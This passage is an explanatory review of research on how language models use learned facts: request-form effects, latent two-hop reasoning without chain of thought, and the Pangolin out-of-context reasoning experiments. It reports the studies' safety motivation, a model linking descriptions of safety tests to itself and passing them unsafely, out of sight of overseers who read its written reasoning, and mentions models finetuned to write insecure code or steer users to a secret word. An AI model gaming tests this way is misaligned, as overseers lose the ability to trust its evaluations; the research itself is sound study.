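Only the first of these prompts matches anything in the second stage, and neither copy had been trained on the other four. The statement-only copy still scored zero on the list entry after four times as much training on the new facts. It needed practice with similar prompts, and the facts in that practice hardly mattered. Earlier training on currencies raised accuracy on the list entry to 90.0%, and training that gave every country the wrong capital raised it to 63.9%. But accuracy improved little on the last two prompts in the table, which share no two-token sequence with the practiced forms.

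Jang and colleagues traced the difference to the network's hidden state, the list of numbers it has computed at a given layer, at the position just before the answer. They gave the statement-only copy the list entry and replaced this state with the one from the ordinary statement about the same country. Accuracy rose from zero to 96.3%. The opposite swap cut accuracy on the statement from 99.7% to 2.3%. Using a state from a statement about another country raised accuracy on the list entry to 95.1%, and using one from a sentence about currencies raised it to 94.6%. The state therefore does not have to contain the answer. It seems to determine what sort of thing the later layers retrieve, and they find the capital using the country's name elsewhere in the prompt.

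The final word explains only part of this effect. At the lowest layer, swapping the state is the same as replacing the last token, a colon, with "is". At the fourth layer, a state from "The weather today is" still brought accuracy to 73.4%. By the sixth, it restored almost nothing, while states from sentences about a country still restored 70% or more.

The last experiment changed the state during learning. The second-stage sentences stayed the same, but at the position before the capital the team added

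d = (average state for another form) − (average state for the statement)

to the network's own state. The averages came from other facts. For each sentence, a random draw decided whether to use the list entry, the key-value entry, the question, or no shift at all. The model thus learned to produce each capital from a state like the one that another kind of prompt would create. After training, the team removed the shift and tested the model normally. Accuracy on "The capital of X:", a form they had not used to calculate any shift, was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% without the intervention and 10.0% with random shifts of the same size.

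All of these prompts run forward, from country to capital, so the study doesn't show that a similar intervention would help with reverse questions. The inverse search results suggest it wouldn't. Practicing a form of forward prompt on some facts helped with others, but practicing reversed questions about 50,000 people didn't help with questions about the rest.

### How far small models can stand in for large ones

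The main objection to this work is that small models trained on template sentences may behave differently from large models trained on the internet. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had at most about 700 million weights and were trained on little besides biographies. They had to learn which months are even from the finetuning questions alone, whereas any commercial model has learned this from other text. Allen-Zhu and Li reply that a larger model should not be necessary because their data were clean and their training long, and that models 5.5 times the size gave similar results. But that range is narrow compared with the 500-fold range of model sizes in the GPT-3 tests.

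The reply is strongest for inverse search, because Llama 3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both large models pretrained on ordinary text, failed in the same way in controlled reversal tests. It is much weaker for classification and comparison, because accuracy rose with more finetuning data in the biography experiments and with model size in the comparisons of real entities.

Real text already describes well-known people in many ways, which provides much of the remedy for storage problems. The experiment with added biographies suggests that this variety also helps with obscure people, but a gap remains between the two groups. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages they sampled and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. Without reasoning, it could recall 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages and 84.6% of those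 from the most-visited.

The request-form result seems to depend more on a model's training data than on its size. After training on statements only, Pythia with 1.4 billion weights completed 4.0% of the list entries and Llama 3.2 with about 1 billion completed 4.8%, but Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion completed 60.3%. Qwen's pretraining presumably included some of the practice that the first stage supplies. Chat models have had far more of it, which may be why Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in any of their 13 models. However, they compared only two wordings of a normal question and did not test anything as bare as a list entry.

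## Two facts in one step: a failure that has partly receded

To compare two people's birth months, a model can look up the two facts in either order or at the same time, but a two-hop question allows only one order. Suppose a model has learned from separate documents that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in Showing, an invented city. If asked in which city Russ's spouse was born, the model has to recall that the spouse is Hay before it can look up the birthplace, because the question doesn't mention Hay. Hay is the bridge entity, the unstated item that joins the two facts.

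Both lookups run forward, so the reversal curse doesn't apply. A chain of thought makes the task easy, because once the model has written "Hay", it only has to answer an ordinary question about Hay. Without written steps, it has to do both lookups inside the network before it writes the first word of its answer. Models get anywhere from none to more than half of such questions right, depending on the model and the facts.

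### Invented couples and their birthplaces

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, finetuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 invented triplets of a person, a spouse and a city. They wrote 30 paraphrases of each fact and kept the two facts of a triplet in separate documents. To show the models what kind of answer to give, they also included the two-hop question for 450 of the triplets, sometimes with an immediate answer and sometimes with a chain of thought. They then tested the models on the other 243 triplets, for which the training data contained only the separate facts.

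The models recalled single facts well and could combine them when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was 0%, and GPT-4o did no better than Llama 3 8B. The models also assigned the correct city no more probability than chance, so they had not even partly learned to combine the facts without writing out the steps.

### Looking things up in the right order

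One explanation is that the model looks up the two facts in the wrong order. A transformer runs its layers once for each token, from bottom to top. If it recalls Russ's spouse in layer 20 but can only look up Hay's birthplace in layer 12, it finds the name too late to look up the birthplace. Learning the two facts separately does not push a model to put the first lookup in a lower layer than the second. Some evidence from pretrained models supports this explanation. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which copying a network's state from a later layer into an earlier one improved its answers to multi-hop questions.

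Balesni and colleagues tested the account by storing the facts about spouses in lower layers and the facts about birthplaces in higher ones, which forced the right order. Immediate answers did not improve, so the right order is not enough, though it may still be necessary.

They also tried to make the network work out the bridge entity partway through a question, by adding a term to the training loss:

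L = L_LM + c · L_aux

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting text, and c sets the weight of the extra term. In one version, L_aux was low if the name "Hay" could be read off the network's internal state. In the other, it was low if that state resembled the embedding of "Hay". Neither version raised accuracy. The extra loss reached zero on the training questions but stayed near chance on the test questions. The models had therefore learned to represent only the bridge entities in the training questions, so the experiment can't show whether representing Hay correctly would have raised accuracy.

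Balesni and colleagues suspect that the failure occurs because the network represents Hay differently when producing the name than when reading it. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" produces an internal state that makes the network output the word "Hay". Looking up Hay's birthplace normally starts from the state the network is in after reading "Hay". If the two states differ too much, the second lookup can't use the result of the first.

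### When the two facts do combine

Llama 3 8B did better when the two facts appeared together. It answered some two-hop questions in one step if both facts of a triplet had always appeared in the same training document, although unrelated text between them could lower its accuracy. It also answered some without finetuning when the prompt contained both facts mixed with those of ten other triplets.

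The result for shared documents is weaker evidence of latent reasoning than it looks. A document that mentions Russ and then Showing trains the model to predict Showing from Russ, so it can do this without using Hay.

A test that combines an invented fact with a natural fact, meaning one the model learned in pretraining, rules out this shortcut. Balesni and colleagues finetuned Llama 3 8B on statements such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked for the release year of Nadia's favorite language. No training text links Nadia to that year. They used 17 sets of about 20 such facts, covering favorite languages, countries of birth and other relations. The model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the natural ones, but answered only about 20% of the two-hop questions without a chain of thought. It would have scored about 65% if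 it had combined every pair of facts it knew. The 20% score still shows that the architecture allows latent two-hop reasoning.

This result changed the paper's conclusion. According to the title of the 2024 version, models trained on A→B and B→C fail to learn A→C. The 2025 revision drops the word "curse" from the title and concludes that language models are undeniably capable of latent two-hop reasoning, though it leaves open how the ability changes with size. It also cautions that tests can show false successes because of shortcuts and false failures because of artificial training. The original finding about pairs of invented facts has not changed.

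Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested the idea that the bridge entity is in the wrong form. The method adds a term to finetuning that compares two internal states at the same layer:

L_read = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

In the Scala example, h is the finetuned model's state after a phrase such as "the favorite programming language of Nadia", and e is the original model's state after reading "This is about Scala". Reducing L_read teaches the model to treat the phrase as if it were the word "Scala". A second term keeps the model from changing how it treats the same phrase about other people. The training data contained no two-hop questions.

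On the mixed test of Balesni and colleagues, Llama 3 8B scored 17% with ordinary finetuning, close to the original result. Shi's method raised the score to 49%, while training with the two extra losses from the earlier study gave at most 22%. The model scored 67% when the question named the real entity, so with Shi's method it combined the facts in about three-quarters of the cases where it could have.

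Shi also changed facts about real people, such as their country of citizenship, and asked about the new country's head of state. The finetuned models could state the new country but often answered the two-hop question wrongly, and many of their wrong answers were the name of the country. Replacing only the internal state at the bridge with the state the model produces when it reads the new country's name raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B from 21–28% to about 55%. The second lookup evidently still worked once it had the right input. The method works only if the model already understands the bridge entity, though. Scala and Japan meet this condition, but Hay, who appears in only a few invented facts, may not.

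### Real facts and the problem of shortcuts

Testing models on natural facts avoids the artificiality of finetuning, but makes it harder to tell whether a correct answer came from combining two facts. A model can name Yoko Ono as the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" because many texts mention her together with the song. A model that has learned that Scarlett Johansson is American might also correctly guess that the United States hosted the Summer Olympics in the year she was born.

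Models sometimes succeed without shortcuts. On questions chosen to exclude guesses and pairs that might have appeared together in training text, the best models of 2024 could combine about 80% of the pairs of facts they knew when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year, as in the Olympics question. This is probably because many texts give a country as an answer and then add another fact about it, while far fewer do this with a year. A model's average score on two-hop questions can therefore depend more on the choice of questions than on the model.

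A set of questions published in January 2026 makes shortcuts unlikely by joining facts that have no natural connection. One asks which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. Claude Opus 4.5 knew 99.7% of the individual facts and answered 96.8% of the combined questions when it could reason in writing, so the questions themselves are not unreasonable. Without written reasoning, scores were much lower:

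| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, best reported | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, best reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | 9.7% | – | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. GPT-4's 3.9% on three-hop questions is also no better than guessing, so only Gemini 3 Pro was clearly able to handle them.

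The best scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro depended on filler tokens. After the question, the prompt counted from 1 to 300, and the model then had to answer immediately. The numbers contain no information about the question, but the network does some computation at each one, which gives it more opportunities to retrieve a fact and pass it on. Unlike filler, a chain of thought increases the number of layers a result can pass through in sequence, because the model writes a word and then reads it again from the bottom layer. Repeating the question several times helped about as much as counting. Filler made no difference in the biography experiments, so perhaps only larger or better-trained models acquire the ability to use it.

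The Gemini scores are uncertain because Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. To get answers without it, the tester wrote the beginning of the model's reply, gave it 20 worked examples, and marked an answer wrong if any reasoning came back with it. The 60% score is too high if the model sometimes reasoned without the interface returning the text, and too low if the unusual format confused it. The tester put the chance of a serious overestimate at a little under 10%. The near-chance scores on four hops support that judgment, because hidden written reasoning should have helped there too.

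Both the order of the hops and the number of facts make these questions hard. Gemini 3 Pro got 89% right when asked to add two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and somebody's age at death. Its accuracy fell to 36% when it had to name the element whose atomic number equaled such a sum. The model can recall the two numbers in parallel, but it can't look up the element until it has computed the sum.

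Nobody appears to have published scores for later models on the same questions, but a smaller test suggests that the limit has moved. It compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, with at least 20 attempts at each and no reasoning tokens reported. To answer one prompt, a model had to identify the inventor that Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Other versions replaced the name of the city with a longer and longer description:

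| How the question identifies Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| Farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

These results come from repeated attempts at a few hand-picked questions, not a benchmark, and Astra may not have carried out every step. But it scored at least as high as Sol on all 24 prompts, and it succeeded on chains that no model in the January test could solve.

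The improvement extends beyond trivia. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks with written reasoning blocked. It measures difficulty partly by how long tasks take people. Before Astra, models could manage tasks that take people two or three minutes, and that time was doubling about once a year. In early measurements, Astra could manage tasks that take people about 30 minutes.

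Open models are still limited to short chains of facts. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested large models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with reasoning switched off, using only chains of facts that each model knew individually. The models answered between 37% and 64% of two-hop questions from memory, but at most 12% of those with four or more hops. When the facts were in the prompt under invented names, they answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of three-hop ones. The scores from memory may still overstate how well the models combine facts. Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which Wikidata directly links items that should be connected only through a bridge entity, but this doesn't exclude all shortcuts. For example, the bridge entity in a question about the birth year of the director of *Jaws* is Steven Spielberg, and his biography is likely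 to mention both the film and the year.

### What each extra hop costs

Models trained from scratch show how quickly the difficulty can grow. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 on facts about 500 invented people, linked by 20 relations such as "instructor" and "teacher". The training data stated every fact and included a sample of multi-hop questions with immediate answers. The test used other questions with the same number of hops:

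| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions that were enough | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

With these amounts, the models scored about 95% on three hops and close to 100% on two and four. With half as many questions, they scored below 7% on three and four hops. The models generalized from an eighth of the four-hop questions to the rest, so they did not simply memorize the answers. But the number of training questions they needed rose tenfold with each added hop.

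Yao and colleagues attribute the need for so many practice questions to the number of ways that relations can combine. With 20 relations, there are 400 two-hop combinations and 160,000 four-hop ones. When the first two relations in a four-hop question were always the same, 20,000 practice questions were enough. Learning two-hop and three-hop questions first also reduced the number of four-hop questions a model needed, from 2 million to 100,000.

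These models do seem to work in the order that the layer-order account describes. To find where the four-hop model used each intermediate person, the team replaced its internal state at one layer with the state from a question in which only that person differed. The first person mattered mostly in layer 1, the second in layers 2 and 3, and later ones higher up. The team also proves that, for some sets of relations, a transformer that answers k-hop questions needs at least

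L ≥ k / (8pdH)

layers, where p is the number of bits in each of its internal numbers, d is its width and H is its number of attention heads per layer. The proof assumes that the pattern of attention doesn't depend on whom the question is about.

The theorem shows that depth must eventually grow in proportion to the number of hops, but it sets no practical limit. The smallest GPT-2 has d = 768 and H = 12, so with 16-bit numbers, 8pdH is about 1.2 million. The theorem doesn't require even a second layer until a question has more hops than that. The experiment on layers gives much better evidence of why real models run out of layers.

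Pretrained models may be less orderly. Liu and colleagues copied internal states from GPT-J and Llama 3 8B into a second prompt and recorded which people, places or things the model then named. On four-hop questions that Llama had answered correctly, the final answer became readable around layer 4 on average, and the first bridge entity between layers 5 and 6. If the model looked up the facts strictly in sequence, the bridge entity would appear first. Liu and colleagues propose that the lower layers recall many plausible answers at once and the higher layers select among them. They did not find the answer appearing first on two-hop questions, so the layer-order account still fits the questions it was meant to explain.

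Shortcuts could also explain answers that appear early. Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, answered 275 of these four-hop questions correctly, whereas Gemini 3 Pro was near chance on the four-hop questions from January 2026. Llama therefore probably guessed some of its correct answers from the wording, which requires no bridge entity.

### Size, years or exposure

GPT-4o scored zero on combining two invented facts, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% on combining two natural ones. The models differ in size, training date and how often the facts appeared in training, and any of these could explain the gap.

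Size probably helps, but the controlled evidence shows only modest gains. In Shi's experiments, accuracy after ordinary finetuning rose from 30% with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 to 38% with the 14-billion-parameter version. On comparable questions about facts the models had learned in pretraining, it rose from 54% to 61%. For the pairs of invented facts, the only evidence on size is that models as different as Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o both scored zero.

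A minimum amount of training also seems necessary. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu put three birth years and three statements that two people were born in the same year into the prompt, then asked a two-hop question. Transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, answered correctly about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage.

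Developers change the size, data and training methods of their models together, so the passage of time alone doesn't explain the improvement. Newer models also aren't always better, as Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5, on the January 2026 questions.

The best evidence is a comparison within one model, where size and date are fixed, and it favors exposure. Llama 3 8B scored zero when both facts were invented and about 20% when one was natural. Balesni and colleagues found that differences in learning rate, number of passes through the data and paraphrasing did not explain the gap. Opus 4's score also rose from 31% to 52% when the January questions were limited to better-known facts. Gemini 3 Pro scored 53% on the same subset, so its large lead over Opus 4 on the full set came from the less familiar facts. The subset also had fewer kinds of question, which may explain part of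 the change.

How a model has used a fact in training may matter more than how often the fact appeared. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained small transformers from scratch on 40,000 invented facts and on two-hop questions that used 95% of them. The other 5% appeared only as single facts. The models learned to answer new two-hop questions perfectly if the second fact had been the second hop in other training questions. This eventually worked even when the first fact had not appeared in any two-hop question. If the second fact had appeared only by itself, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued.

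Zhang and colleagues explain this by what the upper layers learn. When a model answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only turn it into a word. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to look up the second fact themselves, which they were never trained to do for a fact that appeared only by itself. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* reaches a similar conclusion by measuring how much information models can store. A model seems to have to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions without a chain of thought, but not to answer them with one.

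This fits the mixed results well. Pretraining text probably gives a model practice in recalling Scala's release year after an indirect mention of the language, but nothing gives it such practice with Hay. The invented triplets also provided little practice overall. Balesni and colleagues gave their models one two-hop question for every two facts in the demonstrated triplets, while Zhang and colleagues used about seven for every fact involved. Finetuning on many more two-hop questions might therefore have changed the result, although some of those questions would also have needed to use the facts being tested.

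A change in architecture could remove the need for such practice. Zhang and colleagues trained a version that runs the same four layers twice, so that the second lookup can use whatever the first pass learned about single facts. Accuracy rose from near chance to 97% when only the second fact lacked practice, and to 84% when both did. On sentences based on real Wikidata facts, the scores were 79% and 66%. GPT-6 Astra reportedly also reuses layers this way, which may explain part of its lead over Sol, but OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, not to layer reuse.

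Researchers would be able to separate these explanations by finetuning a current frontier model on two invented facts in separate documents, and then asking a question that requires both facts and must be answered without written reasoning. Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Until someone does, the improvement on natural facts is a poor guide to what a model can do with facts that appeared in only a few training documents, such as which company makes a new chatbot and how that chatbot behaves.

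## Pangolin: a model that reads about a chatbot and must act as it

*Taken out of context*, the 2023 project that led to the discovery of the reversal curse, used facts of this kind as training data. Berglund and colleagues finetuned GPT-3 and Llama-1 models on descriptions of invented chatbots, then gave the models a question and the name of one chatbot to see whether they would reply as its description specified.

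The project grew out of a worry about safety testing. Training text may include papers on how developers test models, and a model that could connect such a paper to its own situation might pass a test without being safe. The team wanted to know whether models can make this connection without writing out their reasoning, because human overseers could read written reasoning and step in.

### Seven chatbots and one prompt

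Pangolin answers in German, and Albatross answers incorrectly. Raccoon gives the antonym of an adjective, Aardvark gives a country's calling code, and Kakapo picks out the name in a tweet. Narwhal labels a fragment of poetry as positive or negative. Quokka replies to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest".

The team wrote five versions of each description by hand and had ChatGPT expand them to 300. One was "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". They checked that none of the texts showed the behavior, so the training data described German replies but contained none.

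Three auxiliary chatbots, which did not count toward the score, each had 300 descriptions and 50 demonstrations. Each demonstration names the chatbot, gives a user's question, spells out the thought that this chatbot must answer in a certain way, such as in French, and ends with an answer of that kind. A model could learn from these that a chatbot's description predicts its replies, without seeing any of the seven tested behaviors. The full training set had 3,150 documents.

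The main test prompt begins "Pangolin is given the input", quotes a question, and ends with "Pangolin:" for the model to continue. The prompt contains no mention of German. The team asked 100 questions for each chatbot and averaged the accuracy across all seven chatbots. A simple program marked the answers for most tasks, such as a language detector for Pangolin.

### More wordings, then more weights

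Training the largest GPT-3 on 300 copies of a single sentence about each chatbot gave at most 6% accuracy, compared with 2% before finetuning. Five passes through the data did worse than one, and the team attributed the difference from the 2% baseline to errors in marking one of the tasks. Word order probably doesn't explain the failure, because in the examples of these sentences that the paper prints, the name comes before the behavior, as it does in the prompt.

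Accuracy rose to 17% with 300 paraphrases instead of 300 copies, and no demonstrations. Paraphrasing only a tenth of the documents was enough to beat the untrained model, whereas demonstrations without paraphrases had no effect. In an online discussion, *Paper on measuring situational awareness in LLMs*, the team guessed that a few especially useful phrasings accounted for most of the improvement, rather than variety itself, but said they had not tested this.

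With both paraphrases and demonstrations, accuracy for GPT-3 rose steadily with size, but the average hides large differences between the chatbots:

| Chatbot and task | GPT-3 350M | GPT-3 1.3B | GPT-3 6.7B | GPT-3 175B | Llama-1 7B | Llama-1 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka: fixed phrase | 60% | 80% | 90% | 100% | 76% | 98% |
| Raccoon: antonym | 0% | 0% | 40% | 70% | 51% | 31% |
| Aardvark: calling code | 0% | 0% | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
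| Narwhal: sentiment | 10% | 10% | 30% | 10% | 15% | 35% |
| Kakapo: name in a tweet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| Pangolin: German | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Albatross: wrong answer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Average of all seven | 10% | 14% | 29% | 37% | 22% | 23% |
| Average without Quokka | 2% | 2% | 18% | 25% | 13% | 11% |

When Quokka is excluded, the two smallest GPT-3 models do no better than a model with no finetuning. Berglund and colleagues report that accuracy improves with size in both families, but Llama-1's scores here rise by one percentage point, all of it from Quokka. Narwhal's scores are also weaker than they look, because the task has only two possible labels and a model that guessed between them would be right about half the time. None of the models came close to that, which suggests that they mostly did something other than label the text.

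Quokka is the only chatbot that gives the same reply to every question. A reader in the online discussion therefore argued that the small models had only learned to associate its name with a phrase that appears beside it in the training text. The team pointed to a second experiment with ten other tasks and no fixed phrase, in which the 1.3-billion-weight GPT-3 still did better than the 350-million-weight one. This supports the claim that performance improves with model size, but it doesn't show that the small models used more than association to succeed with Quokka.

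Accuracy also depended on the wording of the prompt. The largest GPT-3 averaged 42% in the format of the demonstrations, 37% with the main prompt and 19% when the question was written as Python code. Adding a worked example of another chatbot following its description cut accuracy from 34% to 8% with one prompt and from 19% to 5% with the Python one, though the team had expected the example to serve as a hint.

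### Stating a description and following it

A model that fails to answer in German may not have learned what Pangolin does, or may have learned it without acting on it. To tell which, the team asked the models to state each chatbot's task, using 50 prompts that differed from the training text, and checked the replies for keywords. With enough paraphrases, even the smallest GPT-3 stated the tasks as well as the other models did, yet it followed the descriptions only 10% of the time. Larger models needed fewer paraphrases, both to state the descriptions and to follow them.

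The training objective may explain the gap. Many of the descriptions put the word "German" after the name Pangolin, so stating the description is like answering a forward question. But the model has not been trained to write text in German after the name. To follow the description, it has to use what it learned about Pangolin's replies to produce one.

If this were the only obstacle, having the model write the description down before answering should remove it. The demonstrations have a format that allows for this by placing a thought before the answer, but that format raised the largest model's accuracy only from 37% to 42%. The team found no significant advantage for prompts meant to elicit written reasoning, but those prompts elicited it only some of the time, and GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions.

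Larger models do better partly because they are better at the tasks themselves. A model that doesn't know Zimbabwe's calling code can't play Aardvark, however well it has learned the description. Berglund and colleagues therefore also put each description in the prompt, after some worked examples of following unrelated instructions. Accuracy was higher than with descriptions learned in training. It rose with size in both conditions, but between 6.7 billion and 175 billion weights it rose more when the description was in the prompt.

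In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) later found a similar split for ordinary facts. They call a fact active if a model can build on it when learning something new, and inert if the model can only recall it. They assigned an arbitrary animal to each continent, such as a crab to Europe, and finetuned models to match some places to their continent's animal, without mentioning continents or the rule. A model that had learned "crab" for Paris might then give "crab" for Munich, which was not in the finetuning data.

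They repeated this with 70 relations and 11 models of 2 to 27 billion weights. Success depended less on how well a model recalled the original facts than on whether a linear classifier could read them from its internal states before finetuning. Within each model, success had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with this measure, and 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for recall, the number of examples and answers, and how often the places or other subjects appear in pretraining text. The task here is learning a new label rather than acting like a chatbot, but in both cases a test of recall overstates what the model can do with the fact.

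The same caution applies to another experiment in *Taken out of context*, in which two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots. For 40 of them, further documents confirmed one outlet's version. If one outlet was right at least 75% of the time, the largest GPT-3 stated that outlet's description of the other 20 chatbots in at least 92% of cases. The team also tried to make models act on the more reliable description, but the early results were inconclusive.

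### Descriptions that make a behavior easier to learn

A description that a model rarely follows can still affect what it learns next. Berglund and colleagues finetuned Llama-1 7B on the chatbot descriptions, then used reinforcement learning on requests for movie reviews addressed to Pangolin. The reward for a reply y was

R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 · is_german(y)

The sentiment score runs from 0 to 1, and is_german is 1 for a German reply and 0 otherwise. A cheerful English review therefore earns at most 1 point, and a German one at least 10. The requests were in English and did not mention German, so a model was unlikely to get the larger reward by chance.

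After 500 updates, models trained on descriptions of Pangolin replied in German 88% of the time and earned an average reward of 9.16. Control models, trained without those descriptions, never found the German bonus, and their average reward leveled off at about 0.95. Reinforcement learning can only reward replies that a model sometimes produces, so the descriptions must have made German replies a little more likely.

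The control leaves it unclear whether the name mattered, because removing the Pangolin descriptions also removed hundreds of mentions of German. A stricter control would have kept those mentions but attached them to another chatbot. If a model trained that way had found the bonus just as quickly, the connection between Pangolin and German would have made no difference.

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, found a smaller effect of this kind in GPT-4o, a much stronger model. They finetuned it on descriptions of three chatbots, Pangolin, Albatross and Axolotl, the last of which uses words beginning with vowels. They then trained it in seven rounds on replies with increasing numbers of these words. By the fourth round, half of its words began with vowels, a level that a model not trained on the descriptions reached only in the seventh. GPT-4o mini showed no significant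 benefit from the descriptions.

### When the prompt gives only the maker

In the two-hop version of the test, the prompt identifies the chatbot only by an alias, either as the assistant made by Latent, an invented company, or as "the AI assistant with a 64k context window". Each chatbot had two such aliases, and 200 additional documents linked them to its name without mentioning its behavior. New demonstrations for the auxiliary chatbots spelled out both steps, from alias to name and from name to behavior.

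The best model, Llama-1 13B, scored 9%, compared with 23% when the prompt gave the name. Most of the chatbots scored close to zero, but Pangolin was an exception. With a prompt that gave only the question and the alias, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time, though the largest had never done so under the main prompt in the easier test. Without Pangolin, only two of the prompt formats produced any correct answers. An average over seven chatbots is not very informative here, since one chatbot at 63% and six at zero would also give 9%.

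Berglund and colleagues argue that only out-of-context reasoning can explain the German replies, because nothing in the prompt mentions German. This rules out copying from the prompt, but training on hundreds of documents that mention German could also have made the model more likely to answer any prompt in German. Counting German replies to prompts with the other chatbots' aliases would distinguish between the two explanations.

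Success in this test requires three links, and the experiments provide very different amounts of evidence about them:

| Link | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| From alias to name | Latent's assistant → Pangolin | No separate score |
| From name to description | Pangolin → "answers in German" | Reliable at every size, with enough paraphrases |
| From description to behavior | "answers in German" → a reply in German | Weak even when the prompt gives the name |

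The reversal curse could break the link from alias to name if the training text always put the name first. Most of the linking sentences that the paper prints put the alias first, which is the direction the test requires. Every printed sentence that mentions the 64k context window puts it before Pangolin. The company, Latent, also comes before Pangolin in one of these sentences and in the shorter examples "Latent released Pangolin" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". Only one sentence, which begins with the context window, puts Latent after Pangolin.

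These are a handful of examples from about 200 documents per chatbot, and the paper does not report how many documents used each order. But ChatGPT wrote most of them and was told to vary the phrasing, so both orders are probably common. Reversal is therefore probably not the main cause of the failure, although it may have weakened some of the links.

Difficulty combining facts is a more plausible explanation, since models also failed to join two invented facts about couples and birthplaces from separate documents. The drop from 23% to 9% fits this explanation, but it would also fit a failure to learn the aliases. Difficulty combining facts also doesn't explain why the largest GPT-3 never answered in German when the main prompt named Pangolin. If it were the only problem, writing out the name should have solved it, as it did for the couples. Prompts meant to bring out written reasoning gave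 no significant advantage for Pangolin, though they did not always produce such reasoning.

It is therefore unclear whether reversal or composition caused the two-hop failure. Asking the same models two more questions would have helped narrow down the cause. Asking which chatbot Latent released would test the alias alone, and asking what language Latent's chatbot uses would test the combination without requiring the model to act as the chatbot. Sorting the answers by the order of the training sentences would then show any effect of reversal.

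### A lookup or a constant push

In several related tasks, Wang, Engels and colleagues found a simpler mechanism than retrieving a description and then following it, which a correct reply has so far seemed to require (*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, July 2025). They finetuned Google's Gemma 3 12B by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights fixed. In one task, they trained the model to make either risky or safe choices, then asked which it preferred. In others, the model learned distances from an unnamed city, or the outputs of an unnamed function, and had to identify the city or function.

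The team then examined what the add-on contributed to the network's activations, or internal states. They compared 20 positions in a training example with 20 in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The contributions almost always lay along the same line. Finetuning had in effect taught the add-on to do

h′ = h + v

where h is the activation at one layer and v is a vector with a nearly fixed direction, whatever the text. When the team trained such a vector directly, without an add-on, it worked at least as well on the risk, city and function tasks. The vector that the add-on had learned for safe choices was closely associated with words such as "cautious" and "lowering", in several languages.

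For a preference like caution, the vector pushes the model toward a concept it already had from pretraining. That concept influences both the model's choices and what it says about them, so the model does not need to look up a record of how it behaves. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for models finetuned to write insecure code or to steer a user into saying a secret word.

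The city and function tasks are closer to Pangolin's, because the model has to connect something to a particular name. But in those tasks, the team added the directly trained vector only at the codename, such as "City 12345". The team had therefore chosen where the vector's meaning applied, so the model didn't have to learn that from the vector.

Wang and colleagues did not test the chatbots from *Taken out of context*, and their finding does not apply directly to them. Their models learned from examples of choices, distances and outputs, whereas the chatbot models learned from descriptions. Seven chatbots also shared one set of weights, so a constant push toward German would make all seven answer in German. Bozoukov and colleagues found that the vectors for risky choices and insecure code were nearly perpendicular, so seven behaviors would probably need several vectors and some way to select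 among them by name.

The chatbot scores do not establish that the models used a chatbot's name to choose its task. Raccoon received adjectives, Aardvark received countries and Kakapo received tweets, so the input alone often indicated the task. A model that had become more likely to perform any task described in its training text could respond to "Zimbabwe" with a calling code without using the name Aardvark. Only Pangolin and Quokka received the same questions. The largest GPT-3 gave Quokka's phrase every time when prompted as Quokka and never answered in German when prompted as Pangolin. The published scores don't show whether it also gave Quokka's phrase when prompted as Pangolin. If it did, a constant tendency to give that phrase would explain both scores, but if it didn't, the name must have made a difference.

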